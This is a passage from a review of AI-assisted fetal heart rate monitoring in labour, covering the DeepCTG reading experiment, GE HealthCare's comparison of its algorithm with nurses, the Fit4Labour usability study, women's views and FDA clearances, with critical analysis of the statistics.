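In its case for the programme, ARPA-H estimates that 134,000 American term babies a year are born with severe oxygen shortage, and that nearly a quarter of them die or have neurological complications. With about 3.6 million births a year, those deaths and complications would affect roughly 9 babies in every 1,000. The three American hospitals described earlier found HIE in 0.7 per 1,000. ARPA-H may be using much broader definitions, but a better monitor could probably prevent far fewer injuries than readers might infer from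 its figures.

*ARPA-H plans to start combining new fetal monitoring signals in June 2027* (Health Data Management, 2026) reports that the programme will then start testing ways to merge the signals into one result for staff. The teams still need to find out which signals they can measure reliably and whether staff can interpret the result in time to act on it. Kate Arnold, the obstetrician who runs the programme, presented no patient outcomes when she described the plan in November 2026.

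## Clinicians and software reading together

A correct warning helps a baby only if a midwife or doctor believes it and acts. INFANT could not show whether its alerts failed because the software misread traces or because staff did not respond well. A 2026 experiment studied one part of this process, testing whether clinicians predict a baby's condition better when they can see a model's analysis.

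### A randomised test of assisted reading

In *Randomised study of human machine collaboration for cardiotocography interpretation during labour*, Ben M'Barek and colleagues recruited 211 midwives, obstetricians and trainee doctors from 23 countries to read traces on a website. The website offered each reader 100 traces from the public Czech database, half from babies with a cord pH below 7.15. Readers saw the last 45 minutes before birth, along with the baby's sex, weight and length of gestation, and predicted whether the pH would be below 7.15.

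The website also showed the analysis from DeepCTG, the four-input model described earlier, for a random two-thirds of each reader's cases. The analysis included the baseline, shaded accelerations and decelerations, a risk from 0 to 100%, and how much each input contributed to that risk.

| | Without help (2,663 assessments) | With help (5,556 assessments) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 54.0% | 61.4% |
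| Sensitivity | 49.3% | 61.7% |
| Specificity | 58.7% | 61.2% |

The gains in correct predictions and sensitivity were statistically significant, but the small rise in specificity was not (P = 0.14). Midwives, obstetricians and trainees all improved, as did junior and senior staff. Because each reader's cases were randomly assigned to come with or without help, differences in skill between readers are unlikely to explain the gain. But all the traces came from one database, and 100 traces are a small sample of the patterns staff see on a ward.

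Agreement between readers also improved. The researchers compared the majority verdicts of different groups on each trace, and kappa rose by an average of 0.18 between professions and 0.31 between countries. Some increase is expected when everyone sees the same score, even if the score is wrong. The study design also exaggerates the increase, because each group's verdict was based on about twice as many votes with the software's help as without it, and majority verdicts vary less by chance when there are more votes.

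The same problem affects the finding that readers' success rates were more alike with assistance. The standard deviation between readers fell from 12.0% unassisted to 8.2% assisted, a ratio of 1.46. Even if all the readers had been equally skilled, the ratio would have been about 1.41, because there were half as many unassisted cases as assisted ones. The fall is therefore weak evidence that assistance evened out their abilities.

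Two of the researchers work for and own shares in Genos Care, and two others co-founded Sonio. Neither company paid for the study.

### What the gain would mean on a labour ward

The experiment differed from a labour ward in several ways. Readers predicted a blood result rather than choosing what to do, and the last 45 minutes leave little time to prevent harm. The researchers excluded caesareans because the database does not record how long before the birth the trace ended. This left out many of the labours in which staff face the hardest decisions. Readers also had the baby's true weight, which staff can only estimate before birth.

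On the website, readers also saw after each case whether they had been right, so they could learn how far to trust DeepCTG. A midwife on a ward gets the blood result only after the birth, if at all. If she acted on a warning and the baby is well, she can't tell whether the warning was false or her action worked.

The biggest difference between the study and an ordinary ward is how common the outcome was. Judging by the rates given earlier for other cut-offs, a reasonable guess is that 5% of babies on an ordinary ward have a pH below 7.15. The next table applies the study's results to 1,000 labours at that rate.

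| | Affected babies flagged (of 50) | Unaffected babies flagged (of 950) | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians without help | 25 | 392 | 5.9% |
| Clinicians with help | 31 | 369 | 7.7% |

Help from the software would find about six more affected babies per 1,000 labours without adding false flags. But 12 of every 13 flags would still be wrong, and most babies with a pH just below 7.15 come to little harm. If 10% of babies were affected, which is closer to the rate among those tested in INFANT, this help would raise the positive predictive value from 11.7% to 15.0%. Clinicians on a real ward would not flag 40% of labours, because they know that most babies are well. They would probably flag fewer babies, both affected and well, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity.

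The risk that DeepCTG displays would need adjusting as well. If this version, like the original, was trained as though half of all babies were affected, a displayed risk of 50% would mean a true risk of about 5% on a ward where 5% of babies are affected. The "high" category, which starts at a displayed 80%, would start at a true risk of about 17%.

Better prediction may not benefit babies. Ben M'Barek and colleagues cite a 2010 study in which Costa and colleagues gave clinicians the analysis of 204 recordings by Omniview-SisPorto, an earlier product. Correct predictions rose from 46% to 70%, more than three times the gain with DeepCTG. Yet the later trial of Omniview-SisPorto's alerts found no clear reduction in metabolic acidosis. The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect, but it doesn't support the idea that such a large improvement in a reading test will lead to a clear benefit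 on a ward.

### When clinician and model disagree

DeepCTG alone, with a risk above 50% counted as a prediction of acidaemia, did better than unassisted readers at every pH level. It also did better than assisted readers, except at pH below 7.05, where there was no significant difference. So clinicians who could see the model's prediction often made their own worse by departing from it.

The published figures allow a closer look. Clinicians and model disagreed in 34.6% of assessments, and the model was right in about two-thirds of those. The paper gives a disagreement rate of 31.6% without help and 41.0% with it, but two-thirds of the assessments were assisted, so the overall figure works only if those two rates are the other way round. With that correction, every 100 assessments divide as follows:

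| | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 41.2 | 50.8 |
| Only the model right | 28.2 | 21.0 |
| Only the clinician right | 12.8 | 10.6 |
| Both wrong | 17.8 | 17.6 |

Seeing the model's analysis raised the clinicians' success rate from 59% to 71% when the model was right and lowered it from 42% to 38% when it was wrong. The harm from wrong analyses was therefore small next to the benefit from correct ones. If the clinicians had always followed the model, they would have been right in about 72% of assisted cases instead of 61%.

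Ben M'Barek and colleagues suggest that doctors undervalue a model's advice or stick to their first impressions, and cite studies in other fields where software alone outperformed doctors who were using it. This explanation is plausible here because the clinicians had little information that the model lacked. However, some disagreements may have involved risk scores near 50%. The display labelled every risk from 30 to 80% "moderate", so a reader who answered "normal" when the risk was 55% was barely departing from the model's advice. DeepCTG's advantage may also be smaller on new births, because its developers had used the same database to choose its inputs and validate it.

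Clinicians may have better reasons to disagree with DeepCTG on a ward than in a website test, because they know about fever, meconium and the progress of labour, none of which DeepCTG uses. An override rate that seems too high in the test could therefore be reasonable in practice.

An experiment could separate the two explanations. Researchers would give half the readers only the trace and the other half the full notes as they stood at the time, and ask everyone for a prediction before and after seeing the model's score. If readers with the notes were right much more often when they overrode the model, they would be using information it lacks. If they were still right only a third of the time, they would be overriding it wrongly. Giving a second model the same notes would show whether software could use that information too.

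Results from real labours are harder to interpret because what staff do can change the outcome. A trial could avoid this problem by randomly assigning hospitals either to let staff override the score freely or to require a senior colleague's opinion before they override it, then comparing outcomes for mothers and babies.

### GE HealthCare's comparison with nurses

Pardasani, Vitullo and colleagues (2026), in *Non‐inferiority analysis of a fetal heart rate artificial intelligence algorithm*, tested a different kind of program, which labels the features of a trace. Ten experienced American nurses and GE HealthCare's algorithm separately labelled 800 half-hour traces from five hospital sites. Panels of three specially certified nurses then compared each pair of readings without knowing which was the computer's, and could accept one, both or neither.

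The study tested whether the algorithm was "non-inferior" to the nurses, meaning that its acceptance rate was less than 15 percentage points below theirs.

| Feature | Nurses' labels accepted | Algorithm's labels accepted | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 69.3% | 65.9% | 3.4 (−1.5 to 8.3) |
| Variability | 91.4% | 93.1% | −1.8 (−4.1 to 0.6) |
| Accelerations | 92.9% | 89.9% | 3.0 (0.7 to 5.3) |
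| Decelerations | 80.6% | 73.5% | 7.1 (3.7 to 10.6) |
| Type of deceleration | 74.0% | 64.9% | 9.1 (5.4 to 12.9) |
| Contraction frequency | 43.0% | 34.8% | 8.3 (3.6 to 12.9) |
| Contraction duration | 44.0% | 21.9% | 22.1 (17.4 to 26.9) |

The algorithm passed on everything except contraction duration, where it still narrowly failed after the researchers allowed an extra 20 seconds of leeway. It was still measurably worse than the nurses on accelerations, decelerations, deceleration type and contraction frequency, where the whole interval lies above zero. It missed 26% of the traces that had decelerations, compared with 9% for the nurses. Pardasani and colleagues acknowledge that a 15-point margin may hide differences that matter to patients. All of them work for GE HealthCare or for a consultancy it paid.

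Ben M'Barek's experiment compares predictions with the baby's blood results, so a clinician can read a trace in the standard way and still be wrong. GE's study instead tests whether qualified nurses would accept a label, so a program can pass without giving any information about which babies are in danger. *Development of a novel artificial intelligence algorithm* describes how GE trained the program on traces that clinicians had labelled. Those clinicians' judgements are only weakly linked to how babies do, so a program that reproduced them exactly would have the same weakness.

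Acceptable labels could still save nurses time on documentation or help two people on the telephone describe the same trace. A nurse can also check a label against the trace in seconds, whereas nobody can check a predicted 60% risk of acidaemia until the baby is born. GE HealthCare's *Evaluating AI approaches for fetal heart rate interpretation* states that the study did not assess clinical decisions or outcomes, and that the algorithm is still in development and may never become a product.

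### Who should have the last word

Most clinicians who have tried such tools want the software to act as a second reader. In *Multicenter Usability Evaluation and Co-Development of a Digital Decision-Support Tool*, Tome, Laurent and colleagues (2026) tested an Oxford research tool called Fit4Labour with 26 midwives and doctors at three English hospitals. Fit4Labour combines the trace with facts about the mother and baby at the start of labour, and rates the estimated risk of severe compromise as green, amber or red. The staff compared it to a co-pilot. Junior midwives thought it would help them persuade a senior colleague to come, because a number is harder to dismiss than "I'm not happy with this trace".

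The best argument for a second reader is that people and software make different mistakes. In the assessments made without help, at least one of the clinician and DeepCTG was right 82% of the time, more often than either alone. A combined reading could reach 82% only if someone knew which to believe whenever they disagreed, and even two coin tosses would include a right answer 75% of the time. A second reader also works best if the first has already committed to an opinion. Ben M'Barek's readers saw the score alongside the trace, so the study did not test this arrangement.

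A more radical option is to make the software's reading the standard and have clinicians handle exceptions, such as a poor signal or an emergency the trace cannot show. The strongest argument for this is Ben M'Barek and colleagues' finding that DeepCTG alone beat assisted clinicians, though they do not propose it themselves. The US agency ARPA-H is moving in this direction by funding the monitor described earlier, which would combine four signals into one result and recommend the next step to staff. A single result is quicker to read than four curves, but it gives staff less to check when it seems wrong.

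The evidence does not yet support making software the standard. Many and Many judge that typical models do not distinguish affected babies from healthy ones well enough to change how staff manage a labour. If clinicians review only the cases the software flags, they depend on it to flag the babies in danger. At the threshold used in the earlier comparison with obstetricians, DeepCTG missed more than half of the babies with a pH below 7.15, and clinicians working this way would never have reviewed those cases. A lower threshold would catch more of them but cause more false alarms.

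Critics of monitoring reject both arrangements. Kirsten Small, who writes Birth Small Talk, opens her book on monitoring in labour by claiming that CTGs are nonsense, because of how she sees staff use them. The best argument for her position comes from the trials described earlier, in which continuous CTG increased caesareans without clearly reducing deaths or cerebral palsy. If the recording does little good, better software may only make an ineffective test look more scientific. *Smart Pregnancy*, a 2025 review, starts from the same lack of evidence but concludes that CTG needs more objective, data-driven analysis.

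Small's case is strongest for low-risk women, for whom international guidelines already recommend listening to the fetal heart at intervals. It is weaker for high-risk women, because continuous monitoring halved newborn seizures and listening properly requires enough midwives. A hospital could combine two of the positions by monitoring fewer women continuously and using software as a second reader of their recordings.

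### Alarms, reliance and skill

Alarm fatigue is the tendency of staff to respond more slowly, or not at all, when most alarms turn out to be false. K2's software produced alerts in almost every labour in INFANT, so the conditions for alarm fatigue were present, although the trial did not measure it. Raising the threshold reduces alarms but misses more affected babies. Better ways to reduce alarms are detecting the mother's pulse, sending signal problems to a separate alert, and not repeating alerts that staff have already dealt with. The staff who tried Fit4Labour also worried about digital overload because they already had many other programs to use.

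Clinicians can also rely too much on the software. One doctor praised Fit4Labour's colours as a "powerful shortcut", while another participant warned that with such a tool "you will take shortcuts after a while". A green result would be especially misleading if the software lacked important information about the pregnancy. The version they tested had no way to enter reduced fetal movements, a previous stillbirth, bleeding before labour or a baby small for its age, and staff feared that this would give false reassurance.

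DeepCTG misled the clinicians who used it only slightly, but they worked with it briefly and got immediate feedback. Months of mostly correct results might make staff less watchful. Researchers could test this by inserting known errors into training cases and measuring how often experienced users notice them.

Long use could also weaken the skill that staff need when the software fails. Critics of INFANT feared the reverse, that staff would learn from the alerts and read traces better even when the alerts were hidden. Neither side has measured the effect over time. A hospital could do so by testing its staff on traces without the software before they start using it and again each year. The website used in Ben M'Barek's study, which marks the features and then reveals the outcome, might be more useful for teaching than for care.

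Explanations may help staff decide when to trust a result. The Fit4Labour participants wanted to see how much each factor added to the score. Ben M'Barek and colleagues cite a study of chest X-rays in which confidence scores and detailed explanations improved doctors' accuracy and their trust in the model. They prefer a simple model partly because it can show its inputs.

An explanation can also confuse people or make a wrong answer more persuasive. For example, DeepCTG raises its risk score for accelerations, which midwives learn to treat as a sign of health. The experiment showed readers the marked-up trace, the score and the breakdown together, so it can't show which of them helped. Researchers could easily use the same website to run a trial that shows different parts to different readers.

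### Responsibility and what women want

Developers generally leave responsibility with the clinician. Pardasani and colleagues write that bedside staff remain responsible for weighing the algorithm's output and making the decision. The midwives and doctors in the Fit4Labour study worried about their legal position, although some also saw the tool's records as useful supporting evidence when they called for help.

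Records of this kind could lead staff to intervene after every flag for fear of a court case. At the rate in the ward example above, if staff decided to wait after 13 flags, 12 of the babies would be born unaffected, and nobody would review those decisions. The thirteenth case might reach a court, with a time-stamped record of the warning staff had overridden. To judge that decision fairly, investigators would need to know how often staff had safely overridden similar warnings, so hospitals should keep a record of all such warnings, including those followed by healthy births.

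Dlugatch, Georgieva and Kerasidou (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and ethical design*, interviewed 17 mothers and birth parents in England about the possible use of AI in labour. None had experienced it, so their answers were hypothetical. They agreed that people should make the final decision. Asked whom they would believe if a doctor and the software disagreed, the great majority chose the doctor, who could see them, knew their history and could talk with them.

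The same women welcomed the consistency that software might bring. One, whom the researchers call Jennifer, got a different impression every day depending on whom she saw, and was reassured by the idea of an assessment based on data. Consistency can conflict with the wish to have clinicians override the software, because each override brings back the individual judgement that made care inconsistent. In the DeepCTG experiment, human judgement also made predictions less accurate. The women might accept less accurate predictions in order to be heard, but they would need to know about this trade-off to choose.

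Staff who can overrule a computer can still leave the woman out of the decision. In a case that involved no software, another interviewee, Taylor, had a planned induction that she did not want. The junior doctors she spoke to found her alternative reasonable, but a consultant who had never met her refused it. She attributed the refusal to hospital policy. A risk score could make this problem better or worse. Some of the Fit4Labour clinicians expected that sharing the score would support women's choices, while others feared it would lead to more requests for caesareans.

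The interviewees trusted universities and the NHS more than private companies to develop such systems, and several worried that the data would represent Black and minority ethnic women poorly. Dlugatch and colleagues suggest publishing a separate reliability score for each population group. The sample was small and self-selected, and people who volunteer for a university study may think more highly of universities than most people do. Georgieva also develops OxSys, the system discussed in the interviews.

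### What regulators have cleared

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears most fetal monitoring products by finding them "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The manufacturer does not have to show that the product improves outcomes for babies. The table lists what manufacturers are allowed to claim for several current products.

| Product | FDA decision | Permitted use |
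|---|---|---|
| PeriCALM Patterns 3.0 | January 2025 | Marking and summarising the baseline, accelerations, decelerations and contractions |
| Sonicaid Team3 | September 2025 | Monitoring, plus a report before labour on whether the trace meets the Dawes–Redman criteria |
| ANNE Maternal | February 2026 | Collecting, displaying and storing data from sensors and staff |
| Novii+ | August 2026 | Measuring both heart rates and uterine activity through the abdomen |
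| STAN S31 | Earlier approval | Helping staff to decide whether to intervene |

PeriCALM Patterns 3.0 uses neural networks to find features in the heart rate (FDA, 2025). Its clearance describes a test on 70 traces that compared both the software and a group of obstetricians with the majority view of three experts. As in GE's study, the software had to be no more than 15 points worse at finding accelerations and decelerations. The label warns staff not to manage a labour on the software's markings alone. In the US device register, AccessGUDID's *PeriWatch Vigilance® Cues™* gives a similar purpose for another PeriGen product.

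The September clearance for Sonicaid Team3 (FDA, 2025) lists the Dawes–Redman analysis only under antepartum use. For that use, the monitor reports whether a trace meets the criteria for a normal record but does not predict an outcome. Innolitics' *ANNE Maternal* and *Novii+ Wireless Patch System* describe products that supply signals for others to interpret.

STAN comes closest to a claim about outcomes, but the claim is about informing a decision that staff still have to make. According to Innolitics' *STAN S31 FETAL HEART MONITOR*, staff may use STAN alongside the heart rate to determine whether intervention is warranted. The supporting evidence included rates of metabolic acidosis and encephalopathy in 14,687 births in Gothenburg, but the later American trial found no benefit.

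None of these products has clearance to predict a baby's blood pH, brain injury or death, though marketing can suggest otherwise. PeriGen's *PeriWatch Vigilance Flyer* (2026) advertises a system that "automatically identifies patients who may be at risk for adverse outcomes", and mentions its FDA-cleared algorithm on the same page. Both statements can be true, because the software can mark features and then notify staff when they cross limits set by the hospital. But the FDA's clearance of PeriCALM Patterns is based on how well it marks the features, so a hospital would have to ask PeriGen separately for evidence on whether the warnings identify the right babies.
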